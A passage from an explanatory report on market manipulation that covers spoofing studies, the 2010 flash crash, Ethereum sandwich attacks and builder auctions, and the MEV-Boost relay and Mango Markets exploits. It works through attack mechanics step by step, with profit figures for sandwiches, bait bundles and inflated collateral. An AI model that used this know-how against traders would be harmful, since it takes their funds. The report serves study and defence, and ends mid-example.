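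Suppose 500 shares are waiting on each side of the book, with the bid at $99.95 and the ask at $100.05. A spoofer who wants to sell 100 shares at a better price posts fake orders to buy 5,000 shares at $99.94. The book now shows orders to buy 5,500 shares and sell 500. An algorithm that compares the two totals predicts a price rise and starts buying. Once the price reaches $100.10, the spoofer sells and cancels the fake orders. The spoofer's risk is small, because someone would have to sell 500 shares to the genuine buyers at $99.95 before any fake order could trade.

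Other traders can't tell a fake order from a real one by looking at it. They don't know who posted it, and market makers cancel orders all the time for honest reasons. The trader's intention makes the order illegal.

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) tested what spoofing does in a simulated market of 28 or 65 traders. Each trader could either ignore the order book and rely on a private estimate of the asset's value, or use the book to predict which prices others would accept. The researchers looked for stable mixtures in which no trader would gain by switching strategy. In most of the market conditions they tried, these mixtures included at least some traders who used the book.

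They then added a spoofer who kept a fake order for 200 units just below the best bid. Genuine orders on each side of the book totalled only 12 units on average in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. In the smaller market, the traders who read the book together lost an average of 184, about 1% of the maximum total gain from trading, while those who ignored it gained 19. In the larger market, those who read the book lost 238 and those who ignored it gained 40.

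The spoofer's own profit rose only slightly. A spoofer that bought one unit, placed fake orders and then sold earned 206.1 in the smaller market, compared with 201.8 for the same trades without fake orders. In the larger market it earned 50.5 instead of 46.3. A real spoofer would trade more than one unit. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated a market with ten fast traders who watch the order book. It also found that spoofing hurt these traders, and that the harm grew with the size of the fake orders up to a limit.

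When Wang and colleagues let the traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer of them read the order book, but in most conditions some still did. Markets with book readers produced larger total gains than markets without them, even under attack. If all traders ignored the book, spoofing would be useless, but as a group they would lose more than the spoofer costs them.

The researchers therefore tried a "cloaking" mechanism that hides a few of the best price levels on both sides of the order book, which makes it harder to place a misleading order. It helped in some market conditions, and spoofers who probed for the hidden prices spent more than they gained. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a test of compliance controls for AI trading agents, uses caps that likewise limit how far displayed orders can move prices.

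Regulators usually try to detect spoofers instead, and spoofers adapt. Wang and Wellman simulated this in *Market Manipulation* (2020). They trained a detector to tell a spoofer's orders from a market maker's, then trained a second program to rewrite the spoofer's orders to look like a market maker's. They trained a new detector on the rewritten orders and repeated the cycle.

| Spoofer | Profit | Effect on price (original = 1) | Caught by the previous detector | Caught by the new detector |
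|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 411 | 1 | – | 100% |
| First rewrite | 362 | 0.50 | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second rewrite | 310 | 0.30 | 0% | 100% |
| Third rewrite | 303 | 0.22 | 0% | 100% |
| Same genuine trades, no fake orders | 324 | 0 | – | – |

Each rewrite evaded the existing detector almost completely, but the disguise weakened the manipulation. By the second rewrite, the spoofer earned no more than a trader who posted no fake orders. The first rewrite was still profitable, so if a regulator updates the detector too slowly, spoofers can profit in the meantime.

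The result may be too favourable to the regulator. The rewriting program learned to resemble a market maker while changing the original orders as little as possible, and it received no direct reward for profit. Wang and Wellman acknowledge that a cleverer manipulator might keep more of the manipulation's effect. They also trained on simulated orders, because researchers have few identified examples of real manipulation.

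### The crash of 6 May 2010

Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day on 6 May 2010. By the afternoon, the main American share indices were down more than 4%. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The report traces the trigger to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 worth about $50,000 at the time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds figures for the fastest traders.

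- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund group starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. Its algorithm aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** The E-mini falls about 3%. Arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but buy only about 200 more than they sell.
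- **2:45:28.** Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halts E-mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. The price stabilises and soon begins to recover.
- **3:08.** The E-mini is back near its level before the drop.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

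The selling algorithm used trading volume to gauge how much the market could absorb. But high-frequency traders were passing contracts back and forth, which the official report calls a "hot potato" effect. If they trade 10,000 contracts among themselves, an algorithm that sells 9% of volume will try to sell another 900, even though no one has bought contracts to hold. The selling algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45.

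Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, including the accounts involved. They found that the high-frequency traders reacted to price changes the same way during the crash as on the earlier days, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Nobody in the E-mini market was obliged to keep quoting. This evidence suggests that the market could run out of buyers without any malfunction in the fast traders' software. The official report relied partly on an early version of the same analysis, so the two sets of findings are not independent.

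In April 2015, American authorities announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a day trader in London. They alleged that he had used modified commercial software to create a "substantial imbalance" in the E-mini order book and had contributed to the crash (FIA, 2015). Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted placing thousands of fake orders between 2009 and 2014 and making at least $12.8 million from them. The CFTC found that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and had tried to do so tens of thousands of times.

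How much this contributed to the crash remains disputed. The 2010 report emphasised the fund's sale, but Fortune (2016) notes that many critics, including the CME, rejected that conclusion. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders that would trade immediately, but a later academic study found that half of the fund's orders would. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

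Sarao's guilty plea and the CFTC's findings establish that he distorted prices that day, but not how much of the fall his fake orders caused. He also spoofed on many other days without setting off a crash, so spoofing alone was not enough to cause one. It may have done unusual damage on 6 May because there were so few genuine buy orders. In simulations by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful in markets with plenty of genuine orders than in thin ones.

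Sarao originally faced charges with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. He received a year of home detention, on top of four months already spent in a London jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He avoided prison by giving the government "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats, and the Justice Department asked the judge for leniency.

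### Batch auctions, delays, pauses and surveillance

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry out all compatible trades at a single price. In the four-firm race, the quoting firm would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the three snipers would have to outbid one another for the mispriced shares, which would push the price close to its new value and leave little profit. Traders on some blockchains also bid for an earlier place in the order of transactions instead of racing for it, but their payment can go to whoever sets that order.

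With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a trader who is 10 microseconds faster than rivals would benefit only when news arrives in one particular 10-microsecond slice of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000.

The estimated 17% saving is the best evidence for this design, but Aquilina and colleagues calculated it from profits in a continuous market, not a batch market. Experience with batching is mixed. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. In Europe, Cboe has offered short periodic auctions alongside its continuous order book. Aquilina and colleagues also point out that firms that profit from the races have strong incentives to preserve the current system.

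In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers who no longer fear sniping would post larger orders. Larger orders might have helped in 2010, but the fund was trying to sell more than twelve times as many contracts as the intermediaries ever held. Batching does not end spoofing either. If the exchange displays orders before each auction, a spoofer can still post fake ones and cancel them just before the auction closes.

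Speed bumps keep trading continuous but delay messages. A delay that is the same for every message leaves the order of arrival unchanged, so the fastest firm still wins. To prevent sniping, an exchange has to let outdated quotes change while the orders aimed at them are still waiting. IEX, an American stock exchange, does this by delaying incoming orders by 350 microseconds while its own system updates certain orders that track the market price. Other designs delay only the orders that would trade against a quote, giving the market maker time to cancel it. But market makers can also use this time to back out of trades with ordinary investors.

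Between 2016 and 2019, the Chicago Stock Exchange, Cboe EDGA, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange also proposed speed bumps. Aquilina and colleagues wrote in 2021 that regulators had not reached a broad consensus on what to do about high-frequency trading.

Circuit breakers stop trading when prices move too far. The CME's safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds when a chain of automatic sell orders would have pushed the price outside its permitted range of six index points, or about half a percent, in either direction. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopened with an auction that matched orders in a single batch.

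Prices stabilised straight after the pause, but one episode is not enough to tell what would have happened without it. The pause covered only one contract, and many shares continued to fall. American stock exchanges now all halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. They used the 7% halt four times in March 2020. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which can speed up the fall.

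Surveillance works better on an exchange than in a market with anonymous participants, because regulators can link orders to accounts even though other traders can't. Prosecutors still took almost five years after the crash to charge Sarao, only the second person to be criminally prosecuted for spoofing. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, investigators knew little about such tactics at the time. Sarao showed them home videos of the trading and explained how to recognise manipulation in the order book. The government then reprogrammed its detection software, and prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people with spoofing.

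## Ethereum: profit from choosing the order of transactions

On Ethereum, a public blockchain that went live in 2015, whoever assembles the next group of transactions chooses which to include and in what order, and can profit from that choice without breaking the protocol. Unlike most stock exchanges, Ethereum has no rule that favours whoever arrives first.

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, and thousands of computers keep copies of it. To pay or trade, a user signs a transaction and broadcasts it to these computers. The transaction waits in the mempool, a collection of pending transactions that anyone can read. Every 12 seconds, the protocol picks a validator at random to propose the next block, a list of transactions that take effect one after another. Validators must deposit at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency. Before September 2022, miners competed with computing power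 for the right to produce blocks.

A transaction can also call a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. Many smart contracts are exchanges without an order book. Investors deposit two currencies into a shared pool, and the contract calculates the price from the amount of each currency in the pool.

### A sandwich attack, step by step

In a constant-product exchange, the amounts x and y of the two currencies have to satisfy

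x × y = k,

where k stays the same from one trade to the next if the exchange charges no fees. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token worth one dollar. Then k is 2 billion, and a very small purchase costs 2,000 USDC per ETH. A trader who adds 100,000 USDC brings the pool to 2,100,000 USDC. The pool must keep 2,000,000,000 ÷ 2,100,000 = 952.38 ETH, so the trader receives 47.62 ETH at an average price of 2,100 USDC.

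An attacker who sees this trade in the mempool can buy just before it and sell just after it:

| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | – |
| Attacker spends 50,000 USDC | 2,050,000 | 975.61 | 24.39 ETH |
| Victim spends 100,000 USDC | 2,150,000 | 930.23 | 45.38 ETH |
| Attacker sells 24.39 ETH | 2,095,068 | 954.62 | 54,932 USDC |

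The attacker makes about 4,930 USDC, and the victim gets 2.24 ETH less than without the attack. If the pool charged a fee of 0.3% per trade, the attacker would still make about 4,600 USDC. The attacker takes almost no risk as long as the three transactions stay in this order.

Traders can limit the damage by stating the least they will accept, and the contract cancels the trade if they would receive less. The attack above works only if the victim tolerates receiving 4.7% less than expected. According to the formulas in *The Walls Have Ears* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the attacker profits most by pushing the victim exactly to the limit. With a tolerance of 1%, the victim must receive at least 47.14 ETH, so the attacker can spend only about 10,300 USDC on the first purchase and makes about 1,050 USDC. A tighter limit would protect the victim better, but ordinary price movements would cancel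 more trades, and users pay a network fee even when a trade fails.

### Extraction that does useful work

Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a history of maximal extractable value (MEV), give a formula for it within a single blockchain:

MEV(s, A) = max profit(s, σ), over all orderings σ of subsets of A,

where s is the current state of the blockchain and A is the set of pending transactions. This covers more than attacks. A sandwich combines front-running with back-running, which means trading straight after someone else, and back-running alone can be useful.

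If nobody attacks the victim's purchase, it leaves the pool's price at 2,205 USDC per ETH. Suppose ETH still costs 2,000 USDC elsewhere. An arbitrageur can buy 47.62 ETH outside the pool for 95,238 USDC and sell it to the pool for 100,000. This earns 4,762 USDC and brings the pool's price back to 2,000. The victim still gets the full 47.62 ETH, and the next trader gets a price in line with the rest of the market.

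Lending contracts also depend on people looking for profit. A borrower deposits ETH as collateral for a loan in USDC. If the price of ETH falls too far, the contract lets anyone repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount. The contract can't start this liquidation itself, and without the discount, people might not act until the collateral was worth less than the loan. A defence that stops all extraction would therefore stop work that exchanges and lenders need.

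### From bidding wars to private orders

A trader who posted on Reddit as pmcgoohan described the sandwich attack in August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, replied and acknowledged the problem.

Miners normally put the transactions with the highest fees first, so when several bots saw the same opportunity, they outbid one another to get ahead. *Flash Boys 2.0*, by Daian and colleagues, documented these bidding wars and introduced the term "miner extractable value". The losing bots' transactions often failed but still took up scarce space in blocks, so other users paid higher fees. The bidding moved much of the bots' profit to miners. The paper also warned of "time-bandit" attacks, in which miners rewrite recent blocks because the profit in them exceeds the cost of producing them again.

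In early 2021, Flashbots, a company that builds tools for this market, opened a private auction. A bot could send miners a bundle, a group of transactions that go into the block together in a fixed order or not at all. Losing bundles never reached the blockchain, which addressed the problem that losing bids harmed other users as well as the bidder. But bots had to show their strategies to Flashbots and the miners, who could have copied them.

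A further assumption was that every block producer could do the job about equally well. Finding the most profitable order takes specialised software, fast connections and good contacts. Validators who had these would earn more than others and could use the money to run more validators. Proposer-builder separation lets specialists called builders assemble the blocks, so that a small validator can sell its turn for about as much as a large one. The version in use today is MEV-Boost, which runs outside Ethereum's own rules:

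1. Builders send complete blocks and bids to a relay, an intermediary that both sides trust.
2. The relay shows the proposer the highest bid and a fingerprint of the block, but not its contents.
3. The proposer signs the fingerprint and is then committed to that block.
4. The relay publishes the block, which includes the payment to the proposer.

A proposer who saw a block's contents early could copy or break up the profitable trades. One proposer took millions of dollars from trading bots this way in April 2023. Separating proposers from builders therefore moved power from validators to builders, who choose the order of transactions, and to relays, which have to keep the block's contents secret.

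The auction also rewards builders who attack users. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a block has room for three transactions and four are waiting, with fees of 30, 20, 15 and 5 gwei (billionths of an ETH). A builder who takes the three highest fees earns 65. But the transaction paying 5 is a trade that an attacker can exploit for 50. A builder who includes that trade, an attack on it and the transaction paying 30 earns 85. This builder can always outbid the first, so a builder who refuses to attack users will lose blocks to one who does.

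Users responded by keeping their orders out of the mempool, because announcing trades in advance had cost them money. Many wallets now send transactions to builders through private channels. Some use an order-flow auction, where bots bid to back-run the trade and the user gets part of the winning bid. This moved power to the builders and auction operators, who see orders that the public can't.

### Why a few builders produce most blocks

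In late 2022, no builder had more than 20% of the market. By September 2024, two firms, Titan and Beaverbuild, together had 87.7%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, using 889 million transactions from September 2023 to August 2025.

They grouped together all transactions that called the same contract and measured how strongly each group favoured particular builders. Suppose a group sends a share pᵢ of its payments to builder i, who produces a share sᵢ of all blocks, and pays R in total. Its score for the week is

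√R × Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / sᵢ).

If the group spreads its payments in proportion to the builders' market shares, the sum is zero. If it pays only one builder, the sum is 0.69 when that builder has half the market and 3.0 when it has 5%. The researchers added up the weekly scores and treated a total above 108.03 as a sign of an exclusive relationship.

They found 75 exclusive groups, which supplied 71% of builders' revenue from trading. The importance of exclusivity is less certain than this figure suggests, because the score rises with the amount paid, which makes the largest groups the easiest to identify as exclusive. Uniswap's main contract, for example, scored 108.07 even though the exchange is open to everyone, and the researchers removed it by hand.

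Exclusive orders make it hard for a new builder to compete. A transaction sent only to a builder with half the market waits two blocks on average, or 24 seconds, while one sent only to a builder with 2% waits 50 blocks, or ten minutes. Traders therefore have little reason to send orders to a new builder until it wins blocks, and it needs good orders to do that.

From October 2024, the leaders' market shares no longer moved with their income from exclusive orders. Zhang and colleagues think the leaders' existing position now attracts business by itself, and that they subsidise bots to keep their share. They conclude that concentration is inevitable under the current form of proposer-builder separation. Their data cover only one auction design, so the same result may not hold for every way of separating proposers from builders.

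### Sandwiches on orders that were supposed to be safe

Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, looked for sandwich attacks on protected orders on six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026. They searched for an account that bought from a pool and then resold almost exactly the same amount, with someone else's purchase in between. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, the two trades could be up to five blocks apart. To avoid counting ordinary trading, they kept only bots that had at least 100 apparent sandwiches, made a profit on at least 60% of them, and did at least a quarter of their trading in sandwiches.

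| Blockchain | Protection | Sandwiches | Bots | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Users send orders to upcoming block producers only | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | First come, first served | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | Private channels to builders | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | One operator sees and orders all transactions | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
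| Arbitrum | Same as Base | 0 | 0 | – |
| Monad | Similar to Solana | 0 | 0 | – |

The seven Ethereum bots probably belong to a single operator. Their trades were typically dozens of transactions away from the victim's, whereas bots that attack public orders usually trade right next to the victim. This suggests the operator knew a trade was coming but could not control its exact position.

No builder's blocks contained an unusual share of these attacks, so builders were probably not the source of the leak. The researchers found 62.7% of the victims in the records of at least one order-flow auction. One auction, MEV-Share, publishes selected details of each order with a scrambled identifier. Another, MEVBlocker, mixes real orders with decoys and hides the victim's price tolerance. A bot that watches both can scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers in the same way and look for matches. A match shows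 which order is real and may reveal details that neither auction disclosed on its own. A third auction, Blink, shows complete orders to approved bots and relies on them not to misuse the information. The evidence is circumstantial, because an order may also have leaked through a channel the researchers couldn't observe.

Some private orders became public by accident. When a proposer publishes a block too late, the network may discard it after everyone has seen its contents. The researchers found that attackers sandwiched 2,875 private orders exposed this way.

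The losses on Ethereum were small for a market of its size, so private channels seem to prevent most attacks. The outcome on Solana was much worse. Many attacks there were possible because a company called Jito let bots read some pending orders. Jito ended this in March 2024, when there were more than 100,000 attacks a day. Attacks fell at first but later averaged 46,000 a day. Solana's large investors then withdrew support from the block producers who seemed to be helping attackers. Blocks from producers with unusually many attacks had contained 50% of all attacks, and this share fell to 2%, but about 20,000 attacks a day continued.

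By then, the victims were mostly users of a few trading apps. Axiom was the worst affected. It had marked 98.5% of its sandwiched orders with a "don't front-run" flag, but the flag applies only to bundles that go through Jito, and most of the attacks seem to have taken another route.

### Why estimates of the total differ

Published figures for MEV range from a few million dollars to hundreds of millions, partly because they measure different things. The formula above gives the potential profit under the best ordering. Most studies measure what bots earned, and each looks for particular strategies. *Flash Boys 2.0* found $6 million in the simplest kind of arbitrage and presented this as a minimum. Mancino and Sevim also cite a later estimate of $675 million for the period before September 2022. Another study put arbitrage between Ethereum and conventional crypto exchanges at $233.8 million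 for August 2023 to March 2025. Only half of each such trade appears on the blockchain, so researchers have to infer the rest.

Small changes in method can have large effects. Li and colleagues studied bridges, services that take a user's money on one blockchain and complete the trade on another. The first step is public before the second begins, which gives attackers time to prepare. They found that sandwich attacks exploiting this delay made about $560,000 in profit, while conventional sandwich attacks in the same data made only $6,476. Heimbach and colleagues found far fewer attacks on private orders in late 2024 than an earlier study had, partly because outages in the mempool records had made some public transactions look private.

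Fees took 59% of the attackers' gross profit on protected Ethereum orders, so profit estimates also depend on whether researchers subtract them. Payments to proposers are easier to measure, but they leave out what bots and builders keep. In *ePBS, distilled* (2026), a researcher who signs as mike put these payments at 40,567 ETH for the first half of 2026. The average was 0.03 ETH per slot, the 12-second period for one block, but the largest was 568 ETH. The top 0.1% of slots accounted for a quarter of the total. The minimum deposit of 32 ETH may be enough to deter misconduct in an average slot, but it is less than a seventeenth of the largest payment.

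### Writing the auction into Ethereum's rules

*EIP-7732* (D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues, 2024) proposed making proposer-builder separation part of the protocol, so that proposers and builders no longer need a trusted relay. According to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), the change became active on one test network in October. Developers have scheduled a second test for 15 December 2026 but have not set a date for launching it on Ethereum's main network.

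Under the new rules, a builder locks up at least 1 ETH. The proposer publishes the winning bid at the start of the slot, and the builder has until six seconds into the slot to publish the transactions. A committee of 512 validators votes on whether they arrived on time. If the builder never publishes them, the protocol still pays the proposer from the builder's deposit, provided that enough validators saw the proposer's part in time. The rules protect proposers from builders who don't pay, and builders from proposers who steal their trades. They don't protect victims of sandwich attacks, because the builder still chooses the order of transactions.

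It also gives builders a new way to profit. Suppose a builder has bid 1 ETH for a block that includes its own purchase of a token. A few seconds later, the token's price falls on another exchange, and publishing the block would lose the builder 3 ETH on top of the bid. If it withholds the block, it loses only the bid. The slot then stays empty, and everyone else with a transaction in the block has to wait.

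*The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) used price data for 1.9 million past blocks to estimate how often withholding a block would be profitable. If builders had eight seconds to decide, withholding would be profitable for 0.82% of blocks on average and up to 6% on the most volatile days. The current timetable shortens the delay by about a second. The option also encourages larger trades. In a simple version of the model, the builder's best trade is about 0.61σL, where σ is the volatility of the price during the delay and L is the value of the token in the pool.

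In the model, a builder who expects to earn a lot from ordinary MEV in a block has more to lose by withholding it. Other defences that reduce this income would therefore lead builders to withhold blocks more often.

A penalty for withholding would help, but a builder sometimes has a good reason to withhold. If the proposer was late, for example, the network may reject the block after the builder has revealed its trades. Deposits are also a problem, because a builder's balance has to cover its bid. To compete for the best slot of early 2026, a builder would have needed to keep more than 568 ETH idle. The proposal therefore also lets builders pay proposers directly, without the protocol's guarantee. mike expects most builders to do so and expects relays to remain as trusted intermediaries. Sigma Prime's *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam* objects that deposits make it even harder for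 new builders to enter a concentrated market.

The simulation by Wang, Feng and colleagues supports this concern only weakly. Under the new rules, the Gini coefficient of profits rose from 0.17 to 0.84. The coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one participant earns everything. But the researchers compared the new rules with a system in which validators build their own blocks. Most validators already get their blocks from builders, so the result doesn't show whether the change would make today's market more concentrated.

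### Hiding orders until their place is fixed

With an encrypted mempool, users submit transactions in a form that nobody can read. The block producer fixes their order before a committee decrypts them, typically by combining pieces of a key that its members hold separately. This keeps attackers from trading ahead of a transaction, because they can't see what it contains until the order is fixed.

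The delay also holds up useful back-running, so prices take longer to adjust and users may receive smaller rebates from order-flow auctions. If enough committee members collude, they can decrypt orders early and sell the information. They may leave no evidence, and then the chance of a penalty in the attack condition is close to zero.

Encryption also doesn't help if the information leaks another way. A wallet or trading app sees the order before encrypting it, and a bridge can reveal a trade on one blockchain before it reaches the other. Some traders are predictable. On Base, three wallets sold similar amounts of ETH for various tokens about every two minutes, more than 230 times in total. A bot sandwiched these trades, apparently without seeing the pending orders.

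Secure hardware keeps orders in a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Bots can run their programs inside it and examine complete orders, but can submit only harmless back-runs. This avoids the delay that encryption causes, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and anyone who breaks into the sealed part can read all the orders inside.

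Flashbots, Beaverbuild and another firm, Nethermind, use such hardware for BuilderNet, a shared builder that produced 25.5% of Ethereum's blocks in January 2026. They intended it to reduce concentration, but it mostly took over Beaverbuild's business. The hardware makes it harder for others to join. Zhang and colleagues also point out that members who share orders no longer bid against one another, which lets them keep more of the profit.

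### Making the order matter less

Batch auctions, which economists have proposed for stock exchanges, also prevent sandwich attacks. An attacker who buys and sells ETH in the same batch pays and receives the same price, so they earn nothing from the order of the trades. On Ethereum, CoWSwap collects users' requests in batches and has outside firms compete to fill them.

Users wait longer for their trades and depend on these firms to find a good price. If the requests in a batch don't balance, the firm has to trade the rest elsewhere, often in an ordinary pool, where an attacker can sandwich it. To avoid this, firms often send the resulting transactions only to builders they trust, which adds to the exclusive orders that favour large builders.

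Fair-ordering rules try to take the choice of order away from the block producer. In one family of designs, many computers report the order in which they received the transactions, and the protocol follows the majority. This can fail even if every computer is honest. Suppose three computers received transactions A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two received A before B, two received B before C, and two received C before A, so no sequence agrees with every majority. The protocol then has to treat the three transactions as simultaneous or use some other rule to break the tie. The reports are useful only if most of the computers are honest.

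Tron uses a simpler rule, under which each block producer takes transactions in the order it receives them. Bots can't buy an earlier place with a higher fee, but they can get ahead by being faster. Heimbach and colleagues think that Tron's attackers watch many computers for new transactions and try to get their own to the block producer before the victim's, much as fast traders on stock exchanges race to trade at outdated prices.

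Tron states that its rule stops about 98% of front-running and that most of the remaining attempts fail. The researchers dispute this because each bot they found profited on 74% to 96% of its sandwiches. But their method only counts attacks in which the bot got its first trade in before the victim's, so it misses attempts that were too late. The data therefore show that bots can still profit under Tron's rule, but not what share of attempts the rule prevents.

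## Two crypto exploits that tested penalties and fraud law

Ethereum confiscates part of a validator's deposit if the validator signs two different blocks for the same slot. In April 2023, two brothers accepted this penalty, about $1,800, to take about $25 million from trading bots. Six months earlier, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg had inflated the price of his collateral and borrowed about $110 million against it from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. American prosecutors called both exploits fraud, and the defendants replied that they had used the software as it was written.

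### How the sandwich bots lost their money

A MEV-Boost relay should reveal a block's contents only after the proposer has signed the block's fingerprint, called the header. A proposer who then publishes a different block has to race against the relay's version, which has a head start.

Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) explains how the arrangement failed. The relay checked that the proposer had signed a header, but not that the header was valid. Late on 2 April, a proposer signed a header with two fields set to zero. The network rejected the resulting block, but the relay sent its contents to the proposer anyway. The proposer could then build a different block from the same transactions, with no rival block to compete with it.

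The proposer belonged to Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024), they set up 16 validators and targeted three bots that lacked certain safety checks. ForkLog's *US Court Dismisses Case Against MEV Bot Attackers* (2025) puts the validators' deposits at 529.5 ETH, then worth about $880,000. When Ethereum picked one of their validators to propose a block, the brothers posted eight bait transactions offering to buy tokens at any price.

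Sandwich bots readily target orders with no price limit. Suppose a constant-product pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens and charges no fees. The attacker, who has already bought 90,000 tokens elsewhere for about $90,000, baits a bot with an order to spend $100,000 on tokens.

| Step | What the bot expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bot spends $900,000 and gets 90,000 tokens | The same |
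| 2 | The bait order spends $100,000 and raises the price further | The attacker sells 90,000 tokens for $900,000 |
| 3 | The bot sells its tokens for about $999,000 | The bot's tokens would now fetch about $47,000 |

The bot risks $900,000 to make $99,000 because it expects either all three trades to happen or none. Builders honour that condition, but Ethereum's rules don't enforce it. Each signed transaction is valid on its own, so anyone who can read the bundle can keep the bot's purchase and drop the rest.

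The brothers did this on a larger scale. They kept the bots' purchases and replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens, which left the bots holding almost worthless assets. Flashbots put the loss at about $20 million, and prosecutors at $25 million.

### A $1,800 penalty for a $25 million gain

The penalty for signing two blocks was 1 ETH, or about $1,800 at the time, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*. Detection was practically certain, because anyone could compare the two signed headers. In the attack condition, the detection probability d was close to 1, and the gain G was about 14,000 times the penalty P. Even if Ethereum had confiscated the deposits of all 16 validators, the brothers would have made a profit of more than $24 million.

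A penalty of 1 ETH may be enough to protect the profit in an ordinary block. But a thief who can split up a bundle takes the money the bot put at risk as well as its expected profit. In the example above, the bot risks nine times its expected profit.

### Repairs to the relays

Developers released a patch less than 11 hours after the theft. It required relays to publish a block successfully before sending its contents to the proposer. The patch worked only if relays also changed their own network software, because the standard software passed blocks on before checking that they were valid.

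While investigating, the relay operators found a second weakness. A proposer with two turns in a row could request a block so late in the first turn that nobody could publish it in time, then use its contents in the second. Relays began refusing requests made more than two seconds into a turn. Some honest validators then missed their turns, so the operators moved the cutoff to three seconds. The relay can't distinguish an attacker who requests a block late from an honest validator who is far away or waiting for a better bid.

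Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023) count five patches in the days after the theft. They report that the patches, together with existing network delays and validators' strategies, briefly destabilized the network on 6 April, when it discarded more blocks than usual. Flashbots' *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) confirms that the main fix slowed the relays.

Later that month, the person behind the theft disclosed another way to exploit the relays. In return, they asked to be called "low-carb-crusader" instead of "sandwich the ripper". Miller (2023), in *Disclosure*, reports that relay logs showed no use of this method in production. Sigma Prime's *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC* describes another variant, which the company fixed in its own Ethereum software.

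The patches seem to have worked. Flashbots' incident reports up to April 2026 list no repeat of the theft, although other organisations also run relays and might not report there. Flashbots warned that even after the patches, a proposer could see blocks early by running many network nodes, or could surround a relay's nodes and control what they receive. None of the patches raised the penalty, so any new way of reading blocks early could be just as profitable.

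Sandwich bots also remain vulnerable to other kinds of bait. Protos' *Code is Law* links to a report that a bot called JaredFromSubway.eth lost $7.5 million to a trap that exploited its spending permissions.

### Borrowing against an inflated price

Mango Markets let users borrow against assets they held on the platform. Its software valued those assets at market prices from a price feed. Lending this way is safe if the lender can sell the collateral at roughly the quoted price. But for a thinly traded token, the quoted price may reflect a few small trades and be a poor guide to what a large holding would sell for.

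On 11 October 2022, Eisenberg made three very large trades with himself in perpetual futures on Mango's own token, MNGO. A perpetual future is a bet with no expiry date on the price of an asset. When the price rises, one side gains and the other loses the same amount. Eisenberg then drove up the price of MNGO, which gave the winning side an enormous paper profit, and he borrowed against that profit.

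A made-up example with smaller numbers shows why this pays. A token trades at $1 in a pool that holds $1 million and 1 million tokens. The attacker opens two accounts on a lending platform and deposits $1 million in each. Account A bets that the price of 5 million tokens will rise, and account B takes the other side. The attacker doesn't need to own any of those tokens, because the same person is on both sides of the bet.

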